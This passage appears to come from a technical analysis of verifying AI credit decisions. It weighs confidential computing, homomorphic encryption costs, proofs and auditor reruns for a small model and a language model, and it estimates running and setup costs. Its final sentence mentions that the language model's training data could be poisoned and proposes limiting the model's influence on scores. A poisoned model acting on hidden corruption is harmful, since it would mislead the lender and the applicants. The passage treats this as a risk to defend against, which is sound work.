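If the lender proves every decision, confidential computing adds little assurance that the decisions are correct. Conversely, *Where Did My Tokens Go?* points out that a provider can skip the proof for each request if the verifier accepts the hardware's attestation. The lender may still want the hardware to hide applicants' data from the cloud company. Homomorphic encryption could also hide the data, but at the speed measured for Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, reading 4,096 tokens would cost at least $5.86 per application, or $5.9 million a year, which is more than the loss the lender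 fears. Proofs would also be redundant for an auditor who already reruns every decision.

For the small model, the lender could reasonably choose signing, yes-or-no answers and an auditor who reruns everything. For the language model, it could combine signing, a confidential machine, and proofs for contested decisions and a random 1% of all decisions. The running cost would be under $3,000 a year. Setup would cost $48,000 at the staff rates assumed for the small model, so the lender should worry more about engineers' time than the price of a proof. The lender would still need to limit the language model's influence on the score in case its training data was poisoned.
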